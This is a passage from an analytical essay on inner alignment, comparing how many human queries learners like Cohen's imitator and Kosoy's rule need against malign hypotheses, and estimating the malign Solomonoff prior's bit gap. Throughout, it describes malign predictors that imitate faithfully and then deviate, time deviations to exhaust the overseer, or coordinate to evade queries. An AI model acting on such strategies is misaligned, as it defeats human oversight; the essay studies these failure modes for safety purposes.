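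Cohen and colleagues suggest using this early phase deliberately, as *pre-training*. The demonstrator handles the first requests alone, and the learner then uses its posterior as a new prior. The theorems apply from that point with a larger δ. Because the bound depends on the fourth power of δ, the improvement can be very large. If the benign weight starts at one in a million and each of 17 answers doubles it, it rises to about 13%. With α raised to match, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 3 × 10^20.

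The paper also describes a case where this approach fails. At each step, all but one of the wrong hypotheses agree with the true one, and a different hypothesis disagrees each time. Each answer then rules out only one hypothesis, so the weight on benign hypotheses hardly changes. This is essentially Christiano's example.

Malign hypotheses also limit what pre-training can do. In the earlier case of a 510-bit benign program and a gap of 100 bits, pre-training can raise the benign program's weight from 2^-510 to at most about 2^-100. This lowers the bound in Theorem 1 from around 10^622 to 10^128, but the worst case still requires around 10^30 queries if the remaining malign hypotheses trigger them one at a time.

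Christiano answered Cohen that removing hypotheses in large groups works only while there are incompetent hypotheses to remove. A competent malign hypothesis would make a mistake less than once in any feasible period of training, so a million decisions of pre-training would not remove it. Cohen was not convinced that this fast phase ever ends. Christiano replied that it must end if there are any malign hypotheses, and that the concern arises only if there are.

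I find Christiano more convincing here, at least for hypotheses that can choose their moment.

Cohen's fallback argument was that after the fast phase, the number of queries should depend on how the benign hypothesis compares with the malign ones alone, and no longer on its tiny share of the original prior. Christiano wanted a theorem for this, since the practical case for the imitator would depend on it and the existing theorem doesn't cover it. Cohen agreed that the step needed formal treatment, but suspected it would be hard to do much more than restate his verbal argument in symbols and call it a second assumption.

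## A query rule with a known cap on malign weight

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy worked out how a second assumption of the kind Cohen had in mind would help. She sketched a learner whose designer knows in advance a lower bound δ on the benign weight and an upper bound ε on the malign weight. The number of queries then depends mainly on the ratio between these bounds.

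### The rule

The sketch allows only two actions, such as approve and refuse. Each hypothesis predicts one action with certainty, so the clerk is perfectly predictable. The learner takes the action whose hypotheses have more total weight, instead of picking at random.

Before the first request, the learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. The benign hypothesis survives this cut, and at most 1/δ hypotheses are left. For each request, the learner compares the total prior weight of the remaining hypotheses that predict approval with the total for those that predict refusal. It approves if the approval total is larger by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts refusal. It refuses under the same conditions with approval and refusal swapped. Otherwise it asks the clerk and discards every hypothesis that predicted the opposite answer.

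The lead has to exceed ε because the malign hypotheses can add at most ε to one side. Suppose δ is 2^-30, about one in a billion, and ε is 2^-20, about one in a million. If approval has a total of 0.3 and refusal has 0.2, removing every malign hypothesis would change either total by at most a millionth, and approval would still win. The learner therefore does what it would have done without any malign hypotheses. A unanimous answer is safe because the benign hypothesis agrees with it.

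Suppose that only benign and malign hypotheses remain, and all the malign ones predict a refusal of the hospital's urgent payment. They outweigh the benign hypothesis by about a thousand to one, but their lead is still slightly less than ε, so the learner asks the human.

Kosoy makes four safety assumptions:

1. The benign hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the designer knows δ.
2. The malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the designer knows ε.
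3. Any predictor that uses only non-malign hypotheses from the list is safe.
4. If some behaviour is safe, replacing some of its actions with queries cannot make it unsafe.

She expects any alignment method to need something like δ and ε. She finds the third assumption plausible but would like a formal justification for it, and she says people should question the fourth.

### Counting the queries

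The learner asks only when the two totals are within ε of each other. If the remaining weight is W, the side that survives the clerk's answer has weight at most (W + ε)/2. While W is much larger than ε, each query therefore cuts the remaining weight roughly in half. The weight starts at 1 or less, so about log₂(1/ε) queries bring it down to the size of ε. With the numbers above, that is about 20 queries.

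After that, the halving can stop. When the total weight is close to ε, no majority can lead by more than ε, and a single dissenting hypothesis is enough to trigger a query. But each query still removes at least one hypothesis, because the learner doesn't ask when the answer is unanimous. Every hypothesis on the list weighs at least δ, so a total weight of about ε has room for only about ε/δ of them. Adding the two parts gives

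queries ≈ log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ,

which is about 20 + 1,024 in the example.

Kosoy gives this only as an order of magnitude, but a firm limit is easy to derive. Each query at least halves the amount by which the remaining weight exceeds ε, so after 30 queries the remaining weight is at most ε + δ. The benign hypothesis has at least δ of that weight, so at most 1,024 others can remain. The learner therefore makes at most 30 + 1,024 = 1,054 queries.

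The larger part of this count can occur. Suppose that the ordinary hypotheses have been eliminated and 1,024 malign ones remain, each with weight δ. When one of them deviates, the other 1,023 agree with the benign hypothesis, and their lead is 1,023δ. This is below the cap of 1,024δ, so the learner queries the human. The same happens at each later deviation until no malign hypotheses remain. The learner makes 1,024 queries and produces no malign outputs.

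With a gap of 100 bits, ε/δ is about 1.3 × 10^30, and the logarithm has a negligible effect. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles how many queries are needed when the human is predictable, but he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is at least that large.

The rule combines two older ways of scoring a learner. One counts only its mistakes, and the other forbids mistakes and counts how often it says "I don't know". Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum treat these as the two ends of one scale in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Kosoy's learner behaves like a voter that tolerates mistakes while ordinary hypotheses hold most of the weight, but it tolerates none once the remaining weight is small enough to be entirely malign. From then on, it needs at worst one query for every wrong hypothesis still on the list, the same worst case that Zhang and Chaudhuri report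 for a learner that never errs.

### What the cap buys

If the benign program is 510 bits long and the gap is 10 bits, a rule that needs 1/δ queries would make about 3 × 10^153 of them, while Kosoy's rule needs about 500 + 1,024. If the program grows to 1,000,510 bits and the gap stays the same, Kosoy's rule needs about a million queries, while 1/δ becomes a number with some 300,000 digits. The complexity of the human now affects the count only through the logarithm of 1/δ. The part of the count that can grow exponentially depends on how the benign hypothesis compares with its malign rivals, as Cohen had argued in words.

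Pre-training can reduce the logarithmic part further, but not ε/δ if the malign hypotheses get through it without an error.

The benefit disappears as ε approaches 1. No answer can then lead by more than ε, so the learner acts only when the remaining hypotheses are unanimous. With δ at 2^-30 and ε at 1, the limit returns to 1/δ, about a billion queries. Halving the cap to 1/2 only halves the limit, to about 537 million. In Christiano's example of N equally likely hypotheses, all but one are bad, so ε is 1 − 1/N, which is close to 1 for large N. Kosoy's rule may then have to ask about nearly every decision, as Christiano said any rule would.

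A cap that sounds strict can also be useless. For the 510-bit program, proving that malign hypotheses hold at most a millionth of the prior would leave ε/δ at about 3 × 10^147. To reduce ε/δ to 2^10, a gap of 10 bits, the designer would have to prove that malign hypotheses hold at most 2^-500 of the prior.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) derives a bound on the probability that training gives to dangerous predictors. Its argument starts from the fact that a predictor could respond to queries in a very large number of ways, while a given harm typically depends on a much smaller number of coordinated failures. It also requires that nobody has adversarially selected the training observations. A result like this could supply something close to ε, but applying Kosoy's rule would still require knowing how it compares with δ.

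Caution about either number raises the count. Each factor of two by which the designer sets δ too low or ε too high doubles the larger part of it. Errors in the other direction are worse. If δ is too high, the learner may discard the benign hypothesis before the first request. If the cap is 2^-20 but the malign mass is really 2^-19, the malign hypotheses can outweigh the benign one by more than ε once the ordinary ones have been discarded. The learner then acts on the deviation without asking, and its record up to that point may look normal.

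### When the clerk is partly unpredictable

Kosoy was fairly sure that extending the sketch to random behaviour was mostly a technical matter, but one step of the derivation clearly needs replacing. A query is no longer guaranteed to remove anything, because no single answer contradicts the earlier malign hypothesis that predicts 51% refusals instead of 50%.

Christiano expected the number of queries to grow to (ε/δ)² when malign behaviour can consist of small shifts in probability. He gave no derivation, but a square is a natural guess because a shift one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as much evidence to detect. A learner that had to catch shifts as small as δ/ε would therefore need on the order of (ε/δ)² queries.

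Cohen was a little less confident about the extension because, with random behaviour, the probability of a query can keep shrinking while the total number of queries still grows without limit. The theorem for his imitator allows this, but he wasn't sure that it would cause trouble here.

The table leaves out the logarithmic part, which depends on ε alone.

| Bit gap (b) | Linear cost, ε/δ | Squared cost, (ε/δ)² |
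|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.6 × 10^60 |

Squaring the number of queries has the same effect as doubling the gap. With the same limit on queries, a designer who could handle a gap of 20 bits with a predictable clerk could handle only 10 with an unpredictable one.

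There is no known later proof of the squared bound or of Kosoy's rule for random behaviour. Related proven results depend on other quantities. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers a random demonstrator, but its bound depends on δ and not on how much of the remaining weight is malign. Plaut and colleagues put conditions on how varied the possible policies are, and these conditions do not involve prior weights.

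*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a bound on the chance of harm at each step that doesn't require knowing which theory of the world is true. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the chance of harm that the theory predicts, then divides the largest product by the true theory's prior weight times an allowed failure probability. With a prior weight of 2^-30 and a failure probability of 1%, the divisor is about 10^-11. To certify that the chance of harm is below 1%, the largest product would have to be below about 10^-13. A single theory with a weight of one in ten trillion could therefore block an action by predicting certain harm. This threshold is proportional to the true theory's prior weight, so the bound again depends on how complex the true theory is.

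*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) does use a cap on the number of bad models. The designer assumes that at least s of k models are safe. The algorithm draws an output from the models' average distribution and looks up the probability each model gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. If seven of ten models are safe, the algorithm never accepts an output that only the other three could produce. After a fixed number of rejected draws, it abstains.

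The malign ratio matters here too. If there were 1,000 malign models for every safe one, s would be 1/1,001, and the algorithm would use the lowest probability that any model gives, much as the imitator does. One malign model could then block any output. The algorithm abstains where the imitator would ask a human, so the paper gives no count of human queries to compare with the table.

An earlier proposal, *Reliable prediction*, does include the human. The learner answers when all the experts with a good record give probabilities within a fixed tolerance of each other. Otherwise it asks the human and scores the experts on the answer. According to the post, it is hard to prove a limit on the number of queries for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

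### Harmless hypotheses in combination

Kosoy's third assumption needs the closest look, because her learner queries the human much less often at the start than one might expect. With ε at one in a million, it acts on a 60% to 40% split among untested hypotheses, and would even act on a split of 50.001% to 49.999%. The rule protects the vote from malign hypotheses but does nothing to ensure that the ordinary ones are right.

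The sketch also doesn't specify whether the learner finds out afterwards what the clerk would have done. If the learner doesn't find out, a mistaken hypothesis with a large weight could win the same vote indefinitely. The learner might refuse every request from new suppliers for years without making a query, and the limit on queries would still hold.

In another comment in the same discussion, Kosoy considered the simpler assumption that following any non-malign hypothesis at any step is safe. She called this "cheating" because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even when each action comes from a different non-malign hypothesis.

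Suppose that a fraudster asks the payment office to change a supplier's bank details, to skip the usual confirmation call, and then to release a payment. Three ordinary hypotheses about the clerk have about a third of the weight each:

| Hypothesis | Accept the new details? | Skip the call? | Release the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |

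Each of these habits is safe by itself, because A holds the payment, B discovers the fraud during the call, and C pays into the old account. But every column has two votes for yes and one for no, so the learner accepts the details, skips the call and sends the money to the fraudster. It never queries a human, because yes leads by about a third in each column, far above ε.

The version of the assumption in Kosoy's sketch is somewhat better, since it requires the whole predictor to be safe and not just each step. The designer then has to trust the vote among all the non-malign hypotheses, not every way of switching between them. In this example, though, that vote goes wrong. The designer could treat A, B and C as malign, but this would push ε close to 1 and bring back the dependence on 1/δ.

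Kosoy suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy is complex relative to the demonstrator, meaning that even a program with access to the demonstrator's policy would need many extra bits to produce that strategy. This assumption may be reasonable for disasters that require an elaborate plan, but it fits poorly for a payment office, where "approve everything" is dangerous and takes very few bits to describe.

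She raised two further problems that counting votes cannot detect. A user taking an action and a program taking the same action are different physical events, and an attacker might exploit the difference. A malign hypothesis might also cause harm through the physical side effects of the computer running it, whatever answer it gives.

The fourth assumption, that asking is always safe, is doubtful for the hospital's payment if the clerk has gone home. Malign hypotheses can time their deviations, which gives them some control over when the learner has to ask. Even if they can never produce a malign output, they could force all 1,024 queries on one night when the clerk is away. Christiano worried about a larger version of this, in which many well-behaved systems stop and wait for people at the same moment. Kosoy replied that people don't need to begin with trillions of robots under human supervision,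 and could instead start with a single AI project and have it work out how to organise the rest.

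## One malign hypothesis or 2^100 of them

Kosoy's rule reaches its worst case of ε/δ queries only when about ε/δ malign hypotheses share the malign mass and deviate one at a time. The malign ratio alone doesn't show whether this will happen. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen pointed out that a single model with n times the benign weight takes only one query to stop. At a gap of 100 bits, a single malign model would therefore take one query, while the worst case would take about 10^30.

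Christiano doubted that there would be only one malign model shorter than the intended one. If one is 100 bits shorter, he argued, there must be around 2^100 of them, because the 100 spare bits could be garbage or could do something useful. Cohen accepted this, but garbage bits and useful bits affect the number of queries very differently.

### Variants that behave alike

Suppose the malign program is 410 bits long and the benign one is 510. We can pad the malign program to 510 bits by adding an instruction to ignore the bits after it. If the instruction takes 10 bits, there are 2^90 ways to fill the remaining 90, so Christiano's count is roughly right.

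Each extra garbage bit doubles the number of versions but halves the weight of each, so the total weight is the same at every length. The 2^90 longest versions together weigh only about a thousandth as much as the original program, and padded versions of all lengths add about 9% to the malign mass. The benign program has padded versions too, so the malign ratio hardly changes.

The padded versions also require no extra queries. They all make the same predictions as the original, so when it predicts that the hospital's payment will be refused, they all do, and one answer from the clerk eliminates them all. Cohen and colleagues' imitator uses the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives to an action, and 2^90 copies of a prediction have the same minimum as one.

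An error limit based on the number of hypotheses can be far too high when many of them are copies. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes a learner that goes through a numbered list and always follows the first hypothesis that fits the data so far. If the right one is in position m, the learner makes at most m − 1 errors. Suppose m is 1,000, but 900 of the 999 hypotheses ahead of the right one are copies of one program. The learner then makes at most 100 errors, because the first error it makes by following a copy rules out all 900.

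Copies do take computing time. Christiano expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so he worried that a rule like Kosoy's would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about ε/δ. A computer that could run 10^18 hypotheses a second would need about 40,000 years to run 2^100 of them for a single payment request. Removing the duplicates first would help, but there is no general way to tell whether two programs will always behave alike.

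### Variants with different dates

The spare bits cause more trouble if they specify the step at which the program deviates. Two versions that deviate at different steps behave differently, so the clerk's answer to one deviation doesn't rule out the other version.

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) gives an example with almost the same structure. There are 2^n possible inputs and 2^n hypotheses, and each hypothesis labels a different input "yes" and all the others "no". A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" until it is wrong, and that one mistake identifies the right hypothesis. A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain 2^n − 1 times, which is 1,073,741,823 times when n is 30.

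The learner can query at most once per step, however many hypotheses there are. Over T steps, dated variants can force at most T or about 2^b queries, whichever is smaller.

| Steps (T) | Gap of 10 bits | Gap of 20 bits | Gap of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1,024 | about 1.05 million | 1 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1,024 | about 1.05 million | 1 trillion |

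Over a billion steps, a gap of 20 bits allows queries on about 0.1% of steps, or one in every 954. A gap of 100 bits allows a query on every step, so the learner would never take over any of the clerk's work. At that gap, there are far more variants than steps. If they are spread evenly, about 10^21 variants deviate at each step, and each answer removes all of that step's variants at once. A gap of 30 bits is already enough to allow a query on every one of the billion steps, so a larger gap doesn't increase the number of queries over that period.

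This is another difference between the imitator and the mixture. For a gap of 100 bits, the mixture's expected number of malign outputs is at most about 69, however the malign mass is split.

Adding a date makes the malign program longer. Specifying one step in a billion takes about 30 bits, because 2^30 is just over a billion. If the undated malign program is 100 bits shorter than the benign one, every dated version is still 70 bits shorter. If it is only 20 bits shorter, a 30-bit date makes it 10 bits longer than the benign program, and Kosoy's rule discards it before the first request. Only versions whose dates take 20 bits or less survive, and there are at most about a million.

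In practice there may be many fewer malign hypotheses, because a program also has to mark where the date ends. Under the Elias delta code, a standard code for whole numbers, the number one billion takes 38 bits, and 20 bits are enough only for numbers up to 16,383. Some late dates still have short descriptions, since "step 500 million" is much shorter to describe than "step 734,512,009".

The imitator has a further problem when the clerk is partly unpredictable, because α then has to be well below the benign weight. Suppose the gap is 20 bits and, once the ordinary hypotheses have gone, α is a thousandth of the benign weight. A version 10 bits longer than the benign program has about a thousandth of its weight, which is just enough to be in the top set. All billion dated versions can then trigger queries, instead of only a million. A 10-bit safety margin in α therefore has the same effect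 here as adding 10 bits to the gap.

### How many would choose the same moment

The argument so far assumes that the malign hypotheses spread out over as many dates as possible. Cohen thought many would not, for two reasons. Some moments are much better than others for causing an effect, so a decent fraction of malign models should choose similar times. And models with different goals need different false predictions, even when they choose the same time. At the hospital's payment, one might predict a refusal and another a transfer to a different account, and the clerk's answer would contradict both.

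If a fixed share of the surviving malign hypotheses deviates at each important moment, the number of queries stays small. If there are 2^100 at the start, 100 queries are enough when half of the survivors deviate each time, and about 6,900 are enough when one in a hundred does.

The assumption that the share stays fixed is a weak point. The hypotheses that survive a query are the ones that did not choose that moment, so the share that prefers popular moments should fall as the learner goes on. Cohen allowed for this by comparing the benign weight, once the easy eliminations end, only with the weight of malign models that err at a random, moderately important time. He thought that needing a number of queries proportional to this smaller ratio would not be very bad.

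How much it helps when malign hypotheses deviate together depends on the gap. Suppose all but about a thousandth of the malign mass deviates at the same moment. One query then removes most of it, and the gap falls by 10 bits. A gap of 20 bits becomes 10, and the remaining mass can force about 1,000 queries. A gap of 100 bits becomes 90, which is still enough to force a query on every one of a billion steps. Getting that case down to 1,000 queries would require all but one part in 10^27 of the malign mass to deviate together.

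### Who would go first

Cohen also argued that a malign model has no reason to avoid the popular moments for the sake of the others. If the models spread out their deviations, they would exhaust the clerk, which would benefit any model still waiting. But a model that deviates early is caught and eliminated, so it gains nothing when the clerk gives up. Cohen called exhausting the clerk a public good, meaning that it benefits the whole group but no member has a reason to provide it.

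Christiano replied that deviating at a popular moment makes sense only if the learner might fail to query. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% at the otherwise best moment and small at another, a malign model should choose the other. Cohen compared the malign models to firms that compete until their profits disappear. Christiano answered that those firms have no other use for their machines. He said the malign models are more like firms choosing among more countries than there are firms, where no firm would pick a country with no profit if it could still make a profit in another.

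He then tried to show that some good opportunity must go unguarded. Suppose the designer will make only a billion queries, there are two billion competent malign models, and the models gain whatever the learner loses. The average chance of a query across the two billion best opportunities is at most 1/2, so at least one of them has a chance of 1/2 or less. A competent model can do at least as well as it would by deviating there. The learner therefore loses at least half as much as it could lose from the two-billionth-best opportunity.

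The averaging is correct, but the result may matter little, because the two-billionth-best opportunity in a payment office might be refusing a stationery order. Christiano also said the argument wasn't fully formal, because it needs enough models that no single one has much influence on when the learner queries.

Cohen answered that the malign models decide whether to deviate before the learner decides whether to query. The learner queries when models disagree instead of guarding dangerous moments in advance, so a dangerous moment at which no model deviates uses none of the billion queries. If α is low enough to keep the benign hypothesis in the top set, a lone deviation triggers a query whenever it happens, so there is no unguarded country of the kind Christiano described.

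A malign model in this position has little to gain. It could slightly shift the probabilities of actions that the clerk might take anyway, or it could wait in case the operators raise α after a billion queries. It sees an observation only when the learner queries, so it would soon notice that α had not gone up. Cohen questioned whether any model would volunteer to go first.

This reply defeats the averaging argument as long as the operators never change the rule and the clerk answers every query. If every malign model waited forever, none would cause a malign output or a query. But Christiano assumed a fixed limit of a billion queries. If the office stops answering at that point, the next deviation goes through, and a model that expects this has a good reason to wait. Cohen said he thought about the long-run percentage of steps with a query, not the total. A billion queries over a trillion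 steps would be 0.1%, which an office might keep up indefinitely.

Christiano and Cohen also make different assumptions about the malign models' goals. Christiano supposed that every loss to the learner is a gain to every malign model. In that case, all of them benefit from exhausting the clerk, and the public-good problem disappears. Cohen's argument requires that each model pursues only its own goals.

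### Cooperation that costs bits

Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who coined the term "inner alignment", asked why the malign models couldn't solve this coordination problem. Cohen replied that the models get one chance each and don't interact. He added that when two models cooperate, a third that doesn't cooperate benefits just as much, and that such free riders certainly exist because someone can write them as programs. A cooperating model would have to help the free riders too, which he considered a bad move under any decision theory.

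Hubinger answered that someone can write down the cooperators too, whether or not their decision theory is reasonable. He expected them to eventually outcompete the free riders, push the true model out of the top set, and then deviate together. Cohen replied that cooperators would need a larger share of the gains to outcompete anyone. He compared them to people who wait for the fruit on public trees to ripen, while others eat it when it is almost ripe.

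Hubinger's last step fails if α is low enough, because a malign model that waits gains no weight relative to the benign hypothesis.

His point that cooperators exist is harder to dismiss. Cohen responded that if they don't arise naturally, describing them takes extra bits, which leaves them with too little weight to matter. Whether Cohen is right depends on the size of the gap.

A model can cooperate without reasoning about the others. A short wrapper program could run a malign program's model of the clerk and reverse the answer at a fixed date, provided the date comes before the malign program itself deviates. The wrapper has no goal and volunteers, in Cohen's sense, because the date is part of its code.

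Suppose the wrapper's instructions take 20 bits and its date takes 30. If the gap is 100 bits, each of the billion wrapped programs is 50 bits shorter than the benign program and has about 10^15 times its weight. They can force a query on every step, whatever the more sophisticated models do. If the gap is 20 bits, each wrapped program is 30 bits longer than the benign program and has about a billionth of its weight. Kosoy's rule discards them all, and so does the imitator if α is a thousandth of the benign weight. Cohen's objection then holds, and the motives of the remaining malign models matter again.

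Another commenter suggested that malign models might help each other because they partly share goals. A model might prefer that another malign model seize control, if the alternative is a 0.1% chance of seizing control itself and a 99.9% chance that the humans end the experiment. Cohen thought this was possible but would apply to much less of the malign weight. He argued that an agent in one simulated world would probably see very little value in either a world run by humans or a world run by an unrelated agent.

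In the commenter's example, a slight overlap in goals would be enough. If the model values human control at 0 and its own control at 1, it only has to value the other model's control at more than 0.001. But the example assumes that one sacrifice puts another model in control. If the clerk will answer a billion queries, one sacrifice uses up a billionth of them and has little effect on its own. Cohen's reply is also more convincing for unrelated simulated worlds than for the large neural networks the commenter asked about, which are trained to imitate the same people and could end up with similar goals as a result.

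### Every malign hypothesis at once

Cohen observed that the humans' task is easier when malign models act malignly at the same moment. In the extreme case, all 2^100 refuse the hospital's payment together. Only the benign hypothesis then disagrees, and if it is in the top set, one query eliminates all the others.

If the benign hypothesis is missing from the top set, the imitator refuses the payment without asking, as in Holtman's hammer example. The best and worst outcomes differ by a single query, and α determines which one occurs.

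Splitting the malign weight among many hypotheses hardly changes how low α has to be. If one malign hypothesis has 2^100 times the weight of the benign one, the benign hypothesis has about 2^-100 of the total weight, and α must be no higher than that. The benign share is the same if there are 2^100 malign hypotheses, each with the same weight as the benign one. If the designer sets α to 2^-90 in this second case, the top set has room for only 2^90 hypotheses, and the benign one has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them.

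To avoid a billion separate queries, a designer might want the learner to ignore any hypothesis that disagrees with all the others. Balsubramani describes a rule by Sayedi and colleagues that does this when the learner is allowed a limited number of mistakes. With 2^30 hypotheses and one allowed mistake, the learner at first follows the majority whenever the minority contains at most 2^15 (32,768) hypotheses. It would therefore correctly ignore the dated variants as they deviated one by one.

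But when all the malign hypotheses deviate together, they outvote the benign one. The learner follows the majority and refuses the hospital's payment, a mistake that is still within its limit of one.

Using a sample of models instead of the full top set creates a similar risk. A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined a designer who trains many neural networks and treats them as a random sample from the posterior. If all the networks share an error, they agree and the learner doesn't query. With a gap of 20 bits, 100 networks drawn at random from the benign and malign hypotheses would have about a 0.01% chance of including a benign one. Cohen agreed that such an ensemble could have correlated errors, and said he claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

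## Simulated-universe hypotheses under a simplicity prior

The size of the malign ratio depends on the prior. A prior that counts a program's length but ignores its running time should favor malign hypotheses most. Solomonoff's method, for example, gives a 500-bit program that needs a billion years to make its first prediction the same weight as a 500-bit program that needs one second. The slower program could simulate an entire universe, with inhabitants who have their own plans.

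### How a universe can predict a clerk

Christiano set out the argument in 2016, and Xu expanded it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose the payment office weights its hypotheses by length alone. One of them is a short program that runs a universe with simple laws and prints whatever happens at one spot in it. Given enough time, intelligent beings evolve there. They work out that learners elsewhere who weight hypotheses by length will give their universe some weight, because its laws are simple. The beings can then influence those learners by controlling what happens at spots that a short program would print.

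*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes a passage in which Christiano describes the next step. The beings search the universes they care about for places where someone uses the prior to make important decisions. They favour places where the version of the prior being used gives their own universe a lot of weight. When they find the payment office, they write the clerk's past decisions at the chosen spot, followed by the decisions they want the learner to predict. The program that prints from this spot matches the clerk perfectly until the hospital's urgent payment, when it predicts a refusal.

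Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then switches need not be longer than one that never switches. The program contains only the laws of a universe, with no instruction to switch, and the beings in that universe decide to switch for their own reasons.

The beings never learn whether any of this works. Christiano retold the story in the comments on Cohen (2021), *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a reply to his post. In this version, the beings use a tiny part of their resources to try many kinds of signal at once, such as star-sized clumps of matter or particles with unprecedented energies. They could even decide at random whether to try. A 1% chance of going ahead would reduce the malign hypothesis's weight by only about 7 bits.

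### Two descriptions of the same record

A benign program of this type simulates our universe and finds the clerk in it. Both programs therefore need the same three parts, and the malign one might need fewer bits for each.

| Part | Benign program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Those of our universe | Those of the beings' universe |
| Rule for reading out data | How to get the clerk's decisions from the physical state of a disk | How to read a signal that the beings have made easy to read |
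| Pointer | This clerk, among everything in our universe | This office, among all the learners the beings want to influence |

For the laws, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The shortest known program for it is 6 bytes long, which a friend of Xu's thought contained about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would fit in 8 bytes, and a rule for sampling one cell in 2. With some margin, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's full range is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are the weakest part of the estimate, because no one has found a starting pattern that produces intelligent life.

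Christiano expects the malign hypothesis to need a shorter reading rule than the true hypothesis does. If our own universe ran on the Game of Life, a hard disk would be an arbitrary-looking pattern of cells moving through the grid, and a program would need many extra instructions to read it. The beings can choose whichever signal is easiest to read under their universe's laws. He considers this advantage huge and nearly certain but doesn't estimate it in bits.

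Xu estimates how many bits the beings can save on the pointer. They can ignore any learner whose version of the prior gives their universe little weight. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version that suits them, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If they also consider only the most important 0.1% of decisions, they save another 10 bits. With everything else equal, the gap would be 30 to 40 bits.

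Xu also estimates that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of information. The malign program has to reproduce that same megabyte, so comparing it with a 16-byte universe exaggerates how much shorter the malign program is. The universe's laws may be short, but the beings in it still have to pick out this particular office from all the others they might have chosen.

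### Steiner's estimate

Charlie Steiner, who also writes on AI alignment, expected that counting the bits would show the prior wasn't particularly malign, but he changed his mind after counting them.

He first estimates the length of the benign program. A person who takes in 10^7 bits a second for 80 years has about 10^16 bits of experience to explain. Simulating only the Earth would not shorten the description, because the Earth has about 10^51 electrons and recording their states would take roughly that many bits. A program that simulates the whole universe is much shorter, because the universe's laws may take only a few hundred bits. The program then needs up to a few thousand bits to describe a simple computer as the observer, plus a pointer to one such computer among all those with different memories.

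Steiner thinks this pointer could be very long because of quantum mechanics. If every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, each random bit that reaches an observer doubles the number of versions of that observer, so the pointer needs one more bit to pick out the right one. A Geiger counter that produced one random bit a second would add 10^8 bits in about three years.

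The malign program also needs laws and a reading rule, which Steiner expects to be about as long as the benign ones, perhaps slightly shorter. The first part of its pointer picks out our universe, which takes a few hundred bits. The second part picks out one user of the prior among all the users in our universe. If there is only one user, the second part takes almost no bits, and the malign program is about 10^8 bits shorter than the benign one.

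If there are about as many users as observers, the second part is as long as the benign pointer. The malign program is then longer overall, because it also has to pick out our universe. Steiner thinks most uses of the prior would then be safe, except those by someone easy to single out, such as the first person to base a crucial decision on it.

A commenter on Steiner's estimate counted only the bits needed to specify a place and a time. The observable universe contains about 10^185 of the smallest volumes that physicists consider meaningful, so picking one takes 615 bits. The commenter put the universe's age at 10^62 of the smallest units of time, which adds 206 bits. The benign pointer would then be about 820 bits long. If the malign program needs 300 bits to pick out our universe, the gap is about 520 bits. Steiner replied that this count would be right in a classical universe but leaves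 out the bits needed to pick a quantum branch.

The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 200,000, but this matters for only one of the two budgets. The last column of this table assumes that malign hypotheses spread out their deviations as much as possible.

| Basis of the estimate | Bit gap | Malign outputs from the mixture, at most | Queries in a billion steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
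| Xu's two savings on the pointer | 30 to 40 | 21 to 28 | 1 billion |
| Place and time | about 520 | about 360 | 1 billion |
| Quantum branches, one user in all of them | about 10^8 | about 69 million | 1 billion |

For a learner that never asks, 360 malign outputs in a billion steps is far better than 69 million, or about one step in 14. A learner that asks might have to query a human on every step in all three cases.

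Steiner's largest figure, however, depends on the very strong condition that the single user is the only one in all the quantum branches, not just in ours. If nearly every branch that resembles ours has its own first user, the malign program also has to specify the branch, and those bits cancel. The malign pointer's saving then depends only on the ratio of observers to important users. With one important user for every 10^11 observers, roughly the number of people who have ever lived, the pointer saves 37 bits. The malign program still needs 300 bits to pick out our universe, so the gap is about −260 bits and the malign hypotheses hardly matter.

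The gap would stay near 10^8 bits only if important users of the prior existed in about one branch in 2^(10^8). An office using such a learner has little reason to think it is that unusual. Once the branches are set aside, the result depends mainly on the reading rule. Steiner treated the rule as nearly equal in length for both programs, while Christiano expected the malign program to need far fewer bits for it.

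### Whether both sides pay for the location

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that the pointer penalizes both sides equally. They say that Christiano made a mistake when he first motivated his argument. He noted that the location of the data takes many bits to describe, and concluded that a cleverer hypothesis could do better. But the beings also have to choose that location, and a long description makes them correspondingly unlikely to choose the right one.

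The beings could avoid part of this cost by considering only important decisions that they can exploit. Cohen and Hutter answer that a benign program can do the same. They compare two explanations of the clerk's record:

1. The record comes from an important, exploitable system, and that system is this clerk.
2. Intelligent beings are broadcasting the record of an important, exploitable system, and that system is this clerk.

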